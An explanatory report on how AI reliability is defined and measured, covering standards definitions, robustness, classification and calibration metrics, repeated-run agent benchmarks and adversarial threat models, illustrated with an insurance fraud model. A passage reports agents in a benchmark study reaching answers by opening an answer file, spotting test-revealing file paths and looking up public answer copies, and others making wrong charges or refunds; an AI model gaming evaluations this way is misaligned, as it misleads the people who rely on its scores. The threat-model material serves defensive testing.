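# The reliability of AI systems under adversarial attacks, outliers and missing data, and how it is measured

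## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

An AI system is reliable if it keeps doing what people require of it, for as long as they use it, under the conditions it meets. Engineers have long expected this of pumps, bridges and flight software, and they now expect it of AI systems that read X-rays, answer customers and steer cars, which fail in less familiar ways. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "AI system" for any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs for a given set of objectives.

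Most such systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that developers fit to examples (the training data) instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, an insurer might use a model to screen claims for fraud. The model receives each claim as a list of features, such as the amount, the kind of damage, the age of the policy and the number of earlier claims, and returns one of two classes, "pay" or "investigate". The developers fit it to old claims whose outcome the insurer knows, then check it on a test set of other old claims. They usually assume that both sets come from the same distribution, meaning the pattern of how often different inputs occur. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) calls a difference between the two distributions "distribution shift". The distribution can also shift between testing and use. If storms double the share of roof claims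 next winter, the test score will be based on a different mix of claims from the one the model then receives.

A model that screens insurance claims is more likely to fail on some kinds of input. Adversarial inputs are ones that someone writes or alters on purpose to make the system fail, as when fraudsters learn which claims the model accepts and write new ones to match. An outlier is a data point far from the pattern of the rest, such as a claim for a roof damaged by a load that fell from a crane. If the training data contained nothing similar, the claim is also an out-of-distribution input. A claim form with blank fields has missing data, so the model lacks values that it normally uses.

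### Four blanks in the definition

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk management framework, defines reliability as the ability of an item to "perform as required, without failure ...". The definition comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification from the two main international standards bodies, and is not specific to AI. The entry for *reliability* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, is almost identical and applies to any equipment.

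A claim that an AI system is reliable has to specify the required function, what counts as failure, the time interval and the conditions. "The fraud model is reliable" is neither true nor false until all four are specified.

An older entry, Electropedia's *reliability* (2014), includes the phrase "required function". The insurer has to state that function in a form people can check, such as "send at least 80% of fraudulent claims above £5,000 to an investigator, and no more than 5% of honest ones", rather than "catch fraud".

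The definition of failure can change a model's measured reliability more than any improvement to the model. Suppose a model gets 4% of claims wrong, the errors are independent, and 500 claims arrive each day. If every wrong call is a failure, the probability of a failure-free day is 0.96 to the power of 500, or about one in 700 million. If a failure is a day on which the same model gets more than 6% of claims wrong, the probability of a failure-free day is about 99%. No model is likely to meet the stricter standard. Detavernier and De Bock point out that even a classifier that matched the true distribution perfectly would typically still make errors, since two cases with the same features can belong to different classes. For example, an honest claim and a fraudulent one for a stolen bicycle can contain identical details.

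Electropedia allows the interval to be expressed in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, as long as the units are clear. The choice between time and cycles matters a good deal for a fraud model, because fraudsters have plenty of chance to adapt if it processes ten thousand claims over a year, but none if it processes them in one night. Once the interval is fixed, reliability can be expressed as a number. Electropedia also uses the term *reliability* for this measure, written R(t₁, t₂), which is the probability of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂ under given conditions.

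A system can do well in testing and still have a low probability of running without failure. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024) describes a business-rule engine that went into a banking product after extensive testing. Its probability of running for one hour without failure was later measured at 10⁻⁸. The developers then set a target of an 85% probability of running for 24 hours without failure, and modelling indicated 45 further potential failures, which they found and fixed. The outline names neither the bank nor the model behind the estimate, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the gap between test results and reliability than as evidence of how common that gap is.

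The conditions Electropedia lists are mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. For the insurer these might be web forms or scanned paper, an ordinary week or the week after a flood, and how often the developers refit the model. The owner does not always control maintenance. In another case in the outline, a system calls a supplier's language model over the internet and always uses the latest version. Newer versions performed better, but some changes stopped the model from producing output in the required format, which broke the system around it. This is a reliability failure for the buyer, although for the supplier it is a question of quality.

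ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organisations to build evaluations from their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

### Reliability and its neighbours

Accuracy is the closeness of a system's outputs to the true values. People usually report it as an average, which hides how the errors are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps) that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. Another agent could have the same 60% success rate but always succeed on the same six requests in ten. The airline could then find the other four and route them to staff. It can't do this with the erratic agent, whose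 failures don't fall on a fixed set of requests, and two customers in identical circumstances would get the same answer only 52% of the time.

A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the insurer's training data recorded which claims its investigators chose to open, and the investigators favoured certain postcodes. The model now consistently flags claims from those postcodes. If the written requirement was "flag what our investigators would have opened", the model is reliable, because reliability is judged against the requirement as written, even if the requirement is bad. But the model is poor at finding fraud, so it lacks validity, which NIST ties to objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use.

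Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A model that performs badly on handwritten forms lacks robustness, but it can be perfectly reliable in an office that accepts only web forms. A model that catches half of all fraud, whatever anyone does to the forms, is robust, but it is unreliable if it is required to catch 80%.

Resilience is a system's ability to return to normal function after an unexpected event, or at least to degrade gracefully. A claim-screening system that crashes on every form without a date, but restarts in two seconds and passes the claim to a clerk, is resilient. It is also unreliable if a crash counts as a failure.

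Security means protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access and use. NIST lists the theft of models through their own interfaces as a common security concern. Copying the fraud model this way is a security breach, but it doesn't change the model's outputs, so it causes no failure, at least until fraudsters start testing their claims on the copy.

A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A system that freezes payment on every suspect claim, as specified, may be reliable and still leave an honest family without heating in January. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, to mean how much harm a system's failures do, and they leave it out of their overall reliability score. They worry that an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes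 a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### How much reliability covers

People who accept the same definition still disagree about its scope, above all about robustness and attacks.

NIST distinguishes reliability from robustness. Reliability concerns correct operation under expected use over the system's lifetime. Robustness also covers unanticipated uses, where NIST wants the system to limit harm to people as well. The framework gives little argument for this distinction, but one follows from the definition of reliability, because somebody has to state the "given conditions" and nobody can state conditions they did not expect. Attacks fall mainly under security and resilience. On 9 November, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a separate draft taxonomy for them.

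Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. They chose these four because they found the same concerns when they surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control evaluate critical systems. Aircraft instruments, for example, have to cope with turbulence and extreme temperatures, and would hardly be considered reliable if they worked only in calm air. The group excludes attacks and measures reliability only under natural variation and incidental faults. Its tests of 15 models found only small reliability gains over 24 months of releases. The reason for excluding attacks is practical. An experimenter can make software tools fail with a fixed probability (0.2 in these tests), but an attacker has no fixed probability and changes method when the old one stops working. The group does include adversaries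 in its agenda for future research.

They also answer the more basic objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, so reliability needs no separate study. They agree that this is true of a model that is always right. But as long as models make mistakes on real tasks, they argue, two equally accurate ones can fail in very different ways, as the refund agents do.

The narrowest definition of reliability is in ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), which the ISO/IEC committee on AI circulated formally in October 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists reliability assessment among India's proposals to the committee. The text limits the subject to estimating failure-free operation over a given period in a specific context, and excludes whether outputs are correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. One reason is that testers compare outputs with expected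 outputs, while reliability assessors fit a statistical model to the record of failures and estimate the chance of more. Another is that other projects of the same committee already cover the robustness of neural networks.

This exclusion is hard to maintain in practice. According to the August outline for the same proposal, malformed output and adversarially engineered data can cause system failures, and failures provoked by a fraudster are recorded like any others. The proposal is also meant to build on the idea of reliability in ISO/IEC 25059:2023, a quality model for AI systems that includes robustness in reliability.

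All of these official texts may change. The Indian-led specification reached the working-draft stage on 27 May 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026). ISO/IEC is also drafting a second edition of its quality model, *Quality models for AI systems*, which will replace the 2023 text. NIST is revising its framework as well. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which affects the definition of reliability. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the topic page that now contains its AI work, showed no sign of a new version when it was last updated on 30 September 2026.

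From here on, this report uses "reliability" in a broad sense to mean performing as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions, which include attacks, outliers and missing data if the system meets them in use. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets and how often each occurs. The broad sense fits the insurer's case because its model exists to deal with fraudsters, and their adapting is expected use even on NIST's reading.

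"Robustness" keeps a smaller meaning: holding a stated level of performance when a stated kind of disturbance is present. The two connect through the operational profile, since the overall error rate is the error rate on each kind of input, weighted by how often that kind occurs. Invented figures for the fraud model show how:

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Error rate | Contribution to overall error rate |
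|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 2% | 1.90 points |
| Blank fields | 3% | 10% | 0.30 points |
| Adversarial | 1.5% | 60% | 0.90 points |
| Outlier | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15 points |
| All claims | 100% | | 3.25% |

Adversarial claims are 1.5% of all claims but cause more than a quarter of the errors. If their share triples, displacing ordinary claims, the overall error rate rises to about 5%, even though the model and its robustness are unchanged.

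### Robustness of what, and to what

General definitions of robustness also leave out necessary details. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, start from the common intuition that small changes in a model's input should cause only small changes in its output, and then ask which changes and outputs count and how small the changes must be. They note that one European technical report on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, a standard no real system could meet. They conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a claim about it needs two further pieces of information.

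"Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to hold steady. For a children's video filter, it should be precision, the share of selected videos that really are harmless, because losing some good videos is better than showing a bad one. A shop that wants to detect thieves may care more about recall, the share of thieves it catches, and accept false alarms. If the fraud model flagged every incomplete form, its recall on those forms would hold but its precision would collapse, so it would be robust only as measured by recall.

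"Robustness to what" refers to the disturbance a system has to withstand. Makers of driverless cars have to plan for deliberate attacks, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not need to. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a kidney cancer model with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, to see whether it still detected signs of tuberculosis in a different population. Both groups compared the same score before and after the disturbance, but neither result measures robustness to the other study's disturbance.

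Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to where each model would work: tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while a change of population is the likely problem for the X-ray model. This explains only part of the difference, because the kidney model's training and test images also came from different sources, and an attacker could alter a chest X-ray too. The tests partly reflect which problems each group of researchers chose to worry about, so a buyer who sees the word "robust" has to find out which problems were tested. A useful statement for the insurer to check would be that, with up to three fields blank, the share of fraudulent claims the model catches falls by no more than five percentage points.

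## Performance measures and what each leaves out

The insurer wants a model that sends at least 80% of large frauds to an investigator, and no more than 5% of honest claims. To test a model, its staff run it on old claims. Suppose they use 10,000 claims above £5,000, of which 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 160 frauds and 400 honest claims, or 560 claims in total. It misses the other 40 frauds and passes the other 9,400 honest claims.

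Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, here 9,560 of 10,000, or 95.6%. Recall is 80%, since the model catches 160 of the 200 frauds, and precision is 28.6%, since only 160 of the 560 flagged claims are fraudulent. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims it flags, 400 of 9,800, or 4.1%. The model therefore meets the requirement, with recall exactly at the minimum.

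When one class is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is. For example, if 2% of cases are fraud, a model that flags nothing is 98% accurate. It catches no fraud, but its accuracy is 2.4 points higher than that of a working fraud detector that is 95.6% accurate.

Recall leaves out false alarms, so a model that flags every claim scores 100%. Precision leaves out missed frauds, so a model can also score 100% by flagging one blatant fraud and nothing else. People therefore usually report the two together. Neither reflects the amount of money involved, so missing a £6,000 fraud lowers recall as much as missing a £600,000 one.

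Precision also depends on how common fraud is in the test set. If a supplier tested the same model on 5,000 frauds and 5,000 honest claims, the model would catch 4,000 frauds and raise about 200 false alarms, for a precision of 95%. When the insurer used the same model on its own claims, where fraud is much rarer, fewer than three flags in ten would be right.

### Rankings and probabilities

Most classifiers give each claim a score, and the insurer picks the threshold above which a claim goes to an investigator. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

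The area under the ROC curve is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but the insurer will use only one threshold. Suppose a model gives its 400 highest scores to honest claims that look odd, ranks all 200 frauds next, and puts the other 9,400 honest claims last. Every fraud outranks 9,400 of the 9,800 honest claims, so the area is 0.96. If the insurer has only enough staff to investigate the 400 highest-scoring claims, it will find no fraud.

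The area depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged, although a stated 90% probability of fraud becomes 9%. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the claims to which it gives a 30% probability of fraud are fraudulent. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

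ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |frequency_b − stated_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a model can get a perfect score by giving every claim a 2% probability of fraud, but this doesn't help anyone choose which claims to investigate. Errors can also cancel within a bin. For example, a bin where the model predicts 30% shows no error if it contains equal numbers of paper and web claims, and 50% of the paper claims and 10% of the web claims are fraudulent.

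The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting fraud as 1 and honesty as 0. Lower is better, and stating the true probability gives the best expected score. It responds to both calibration and ranking, so a bad score doesn't show which of them is at fault. It also needs something to compare it with when fraud is rare. Here are three ways of handling the same 10,000 claims:

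| Model | Accuracy | Recall | ROC area | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 560 claims; states 100% for them and 0% for the rest | 95.6% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.044 | 0.0440 |
| Flags the same 560; states 28.6% for them and 0.42% for the rest | 95.6% | 80% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.0154 |
| Flags nothing; states 2% for every claim | 98.0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0196 |

The model that flags nothing has the highest accuracy, ties for the best calibration and has the second-best Brier score, close behind the best. Only recall and the area under the ROC curve show its failure.

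A model can decide some cases and leave the rest to people. The insurer could let it pay the 9,440 unflagged claims automatically and send the other 560 to staff. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides alone, would be 94.4%, and its error rate would fall from 4.4% to 0.42%. If the confidence scores are informative, a plot of accuracy against coverage will show accuracy rising as coverage falls, rather than staying flat. The curve leaves out how accurately staff decide the cases they receive and what their work costs. The 40 remaining errors are all frauds that the model passed with high confidence, so nobody is likely to check them again.

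### Averages and worst groups

All these measures average over cases. Suppose 180 of the 200 frauds arrived as web forms and 20 on scanned paper, and the model caught 156 of the web frauds and 4 of the paper ones. Overall recall is 80%, but it is 87% on web forms and 20% on paper. Worst-group recall is the lower figure, 20%. Fraudsters who discover this gap can exploit it by submitting their claims on paper.

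Worst-group measures cover only the groups someone thought to define. An insurer that doesn't record how each claim arrived can't calculate which arrival route has the lowest fraud recall. Small groups also give noisy figures. If a system catches 4 of a group's 20 frauds, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 6% to 44%, so the lowest of fifty such groups may be lowest by chance.

A worst-case measure scores a system on each input by its worst result across all the changes someone might make to that input. Robust accuracy, the usual measure for systems under attack, is a worst-case measure.

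The choice between an average and a minimum can decide which model looks best. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, tested image classifiers under three changes of conditions and averaged the results. They wanted the top-scoring models to do well under all three. An average is a poor way to ensure that, because a model that keeps 80% of its accuracy under every change scores 0.8, the same as one that keeps all of it under two changes and only 40% under the third.

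### Running the same task again

The fraud model gives the same output each time it receives the same claim. AI agents built on language models often don't, so testers run each task several times. They commonly report pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries but will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

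The right measure depends on the task. Pass@k suits tasks where a check can pick out the good attempt, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. It is the wrong measure for issuing refunds, because an incorrect payment would go out before a second attempt.

The 43% applies to a single task. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth averages 90%, and its pass^8 is also 90%. The average alone doesn't determine pass^8, so testers need the results for each task.

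Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, collected such records for 18 models. They ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks, including changes to car insurance claims. In each run the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools, and a program then checks the final state of the company's database. A wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. These are the results for five of the models:

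| Model | Success per run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Mixed results | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 0 | 129 | 378 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often per run than GPT-5.4, but it gave the same result every time on 378 tasks, compared with 173 for GPT-5.4. A company willing to find out which tasks GPT-6 Astra can't do might well prefer it. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model in the study, but it solved only one in seven of those tasks every time. Mistral-Large-3 also gave the same result every time on 378 tasks, but it failed all of them, so a consistency score alone can't distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra.

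Some of the variation comes from the test itself, because the simulated customer is also a language model and its wording changes between runs. When Li and colleagues audited its follow-up messages, automatic judges marked 6.3% as containing unsupported claims or contradictions, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of those marks. The score also depends on how it is calculated. An agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs did not succeed in all 20, but putting the observed rate into the formula gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%. This method, which the paper uses for its headline figures, raises GPT-5.4's score from 25% of tasks to 31%.

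The same gap appears in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents. Models' scores were two to three times higher for succeeding at least once in three runs than for succeeding in all three. An agent can also be consistent on one kind of task and erratic on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts its analytical tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". GPT-6 Astra's two scores were identical on the "stop" tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on those and steadier on "go", while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. GLM-5.3-Flash's two scores were also identical on the "divert" tasks, but only because both were zero.

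### Twelve measures for AI agents

Outcomes over repeated runs supply just one of the twelve measures in the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues. The group sorted them into its four dimensions, and scaled each so that 1 is best:

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs of a task |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
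| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between two runs, counting insertions, deletions and replacements |
| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average relative variation in quantities such as cost and time |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
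| | Prompts | The same ratio, with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | ROC area: the chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach, over tasks with a breach |

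An agent that succeeds in 4 runs out of 5 has a p of 0.8, so its outcome consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. The formula rescales the chance that two runs agree, so that 50% agreement scores 0 and full agreement scores 1. Two runs of this agent would both succeed or both fail 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With five runs, a task can only score 1, 0.36 or 0.04.

This formula was wrong in the study's preprint. It compared two kinds of variance that don't match, so every task without a unanimous outcome scored zero, including the 4-out-of-5 case. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction.

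The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which released them between March 2024 and May 2026. The group tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent did every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Further runs used paraphrased instructions (with typos and abbreviations), altered formats (such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00") and tool faults, which occurred on each call with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

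Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely, mostly on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The paper describes outcome consistency as low for all models, which fits the preprint's scores of 30% to 75% better than the corrected scores on the dashboard, which run from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it fails so consistently.

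Robustness scores were high for faults and changed formats. On the dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 with tool faults, but only two do with paraphrased instructions. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but do worse when instructions are reworded. The fault test was milder than it sounds, however. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten remains after the retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105), and about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures. Paraphrasing affects the whole task. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search and compound the mistake at each step.

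Recent models are more predictable in that their confidence is closer to their real success rate, especially for Anthropic's Claude models. But on GAIA they have hardly improved at telling which tasks they will fail, and some have got worse. Declining low-confidence tasks would help most models a little on GAIA. It would help hardly any on τ-bench, where most models' stated confidence was no more informative than a random number. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

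On safety, newer models broke fewer rules. The most common breach on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Most breaches were of low or moderate severity.

The overall score averages the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It leaves out safety and ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent that scores 0.69 fails five tasks in six, so it is not reliable at all in the sense of performing as required. The score describes how an agent's failures are distributed and how well it copes with disturbance, so it means little without the accuracy figure. It also varies by task. GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

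The group lists several limitations. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one software framework per benchmark. A language model judged the breaches and may have misjudged some. Setting randomness to zero may make agents look steadier than they are in normal use. The choice of measures is partly subjective, although the group fixed the measures before running the experiments. I would add that the sample is small. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, one task is worth almost four percentage points.

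On 25 November 2026 Princeton University's dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none released after May. Li and colleagues tested some later models, and their results suggest that consistency may be improving. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved far more tasks in all 20 runs than any other model in the study. However, the study used different tasks from Princeton's, so the two sets of scores don't form a single trend.

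#### Would enough capability settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues don't think greater capability alone will make models reliable, because they expect models to stay well short of perfection on realistic tasks, partly because researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that a model that is never wrong would be reliable, and compare this to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group than another.

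In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents acting alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that. By this standard, 99% accuracy is too low, even if users could perhaps live with an unpredictable 1%. Extending the researchers' own trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years, but they don't expect this to happen because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

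Settling the disagreement therefore requires knowing how fast the last few errors disappear, and a study of agents with accuracies between 17% and 80% can't measure that. It does show that accuracy is a poor guide to consistency in this range. In the table of repeated runs, too, GPT-5.4 is more accurate than GPT-6 Astra but far less consistent.

Another objection is that reliability in this sense isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score perfectly on consistency and be poor at its job. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose. This is sensible, but two organisations can then publish overall scores for the same agent that aren't comparable.

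### Do the measures move together?

Testers could save a lot of work if models that did well on one measure usually did well on the others. In 2023, Corso and colleagues at Stanford University checked whether this was true of 234 public image classifiers and 287 newly trained ones. Each model identified animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classified land use from satellite images, or detected breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The team scored each model on accuracy, robustness to changed conditions, robustness to adversarial inputs, calibration, and the ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

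A training technique that happened to raise two scores could create a misleading link between those measures, so the team grouped the models by technique and subtracted each group's average before looking for correlations. They found few. For most pairs of measures, differences in one accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was that models that held up under changed conditions also tended to be better calibrated. More accurate models had a weak tendency to be less robust to attack.

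According to the team's plain-language summary, published by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, almost all changes to training improved only one measure at a time. The summary highlights pre-training as the exception, which means starting from a model that has already learned from a large, loosely related dataset and then adapting it to the job. The full paper gives a more favourable account. Pre-training and data augmentation, which adds edited copies of the training images, each raised the overall score by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and combining several models into an ensemble raised it by 0.12.

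The summary reports that data augmentation did not clearly improve calibration, while the paper reports that calibration gained the most from it. This conflict may be partly because the paper compares the best model in each group with the best ordinary model, which favours techniques that were tried more times. The narrower findings are safer to rely on. Training on attacked images was the only technique that consistently made models much more robust to attack, and rescaling a model's confidence after training improved its calibration without changing its accuracy.

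A later paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), supports the view that the measures are largely independent. It retests correlations that earlier researchers had reported for image classifiers, first on models similar to theirs and then on a broad, diverse collection. Earlier work had found that training on attacked images improves calibration. This held for the similar models, which had an average calibration error of 0.09 with such training, compared with 0.27 for standard models, but the training made calibration worse across the broad collection. Robustness to attack correlated with robustness to image corruptions among the similar models (0.65), but not significantly in the broad collection.

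This also suggests that the Stanford correlations might be different with other models, as Corso and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a buyer has no good reason to assume that a model with an excellent score on one measure would have a decent score on an unreported one.

### When developers optimise for a measure

A measure is useful because it usually correlates with something people want but can't observe directly. When developers choose models by score, they also select ones that score well for other reasons. If the insurer paid its developers a bonus for accuracy, they could earn it by flagging no claims. They could earn a bonus for recall by flagging every claim, and one for calibration by giving every claim a probability of 2%. Anyone who checks a second measure would notice these crude tricks.

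Optimisation in good faith is harder to judge. Li and colleagues used their test environment's pass-or-fail results to train Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by current standards. Its success rate per run rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, putting it ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It may well have improved at business tasks in general, but its score is no longer fully comparable with that of GPT-6 Astra, which, as far as the study shows, was not trained in this environment. Only tests built by someone else could show how much of the gain carries over to other business tasks.

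Sometimes scores rise even though nobody intends to game the measure. While preparing the final version of the agent study, Princeton University's team found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. The correct answers were in a file in a folder that the agents could open. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task was a test. Agents that could browse the web freely went directly to public copies of the answers. Looking up an answer raises accuracy, and it can also raise consistency because the answer is the same every time. The team closed all three routes, although its block on public copies covers only common sites.

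Rabanser and colleagues warn that the same could happen to their own measures, and that good scores could become an excuse for deploying agents too early. They recommend benchmarks that generate fresh variations, with renamed fields, reordered responses and new faults, so that there is no fixed set of answers to learn. More simply, the insurer can keep some of its labelled claims away from the developers and replace them once they have been used to choose between models.

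## Adversarial inputs: errors caused on purpose

The insurer can use old claims to measure how well its model catches fraudsters who had never encountered it, but not how well it catches those who have adapted to it. To measure that, the insurer has to decide what a fraudster could plausibly do and then attack its own model.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, if there is no limit on what an attacker may change, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog counts as defeating an image classifier, because its answer is no longer "cat".

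Some attackers will accept any error, while others want a particular one (a targeted attack). A fraudster wants the insurer's model to approve a fraudulent claim and gains nothing if it flags an honest one, so the insurer only needs to test its model with attacks that use fraudulent claims.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. The defender may still keep a small secret, like a password, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the outputs. Most fraudsters will start with black-box access, but a disgruntled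 employee could give them more. A model that withstands every white-box attack will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse isn't true.

Attackers differ most in what they can change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range. At the strict end, the attacker is given a random input and may make only changes that nobody can see. People who illegally stream a boxing match can make visible changes, such as cropping the picture to get past a copyright filter, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. Other attackers can invent the whole input, provided that it looks genuine or does its job, as malware has to. A fraudster's invented claim, for example, has to look genuine and pay well. At the loose end, the attacker can use any input at all. Attacks that tamper with the training data need a separate threat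 model.

### The worst change within a budget

Most research on adversarial inputs concerns images and uses the strict end of this range, partly because it is the easiest to write down. Let x be an image, y its correct class, f the model and δ the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker may choose any δ up to a size ε, called the budget. The model's worst-case loss is then

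average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The adversarial loss is the model's loss on each image after the most damaging permitted change, averaged over all the images.

The most common measure of the size of a change to an image, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can stay within an ℓ2 limit by changing a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

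Making random changes to inputs and averaging the damage is much easier than searching for the changes that cause errors, but it misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for it. They think this is a good reason to attack a system even if nobody else is likely to, since a system that withstands a determined search for failures will probably also withstand rare inputs that arise by chance.

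### Why tiny changes are enough

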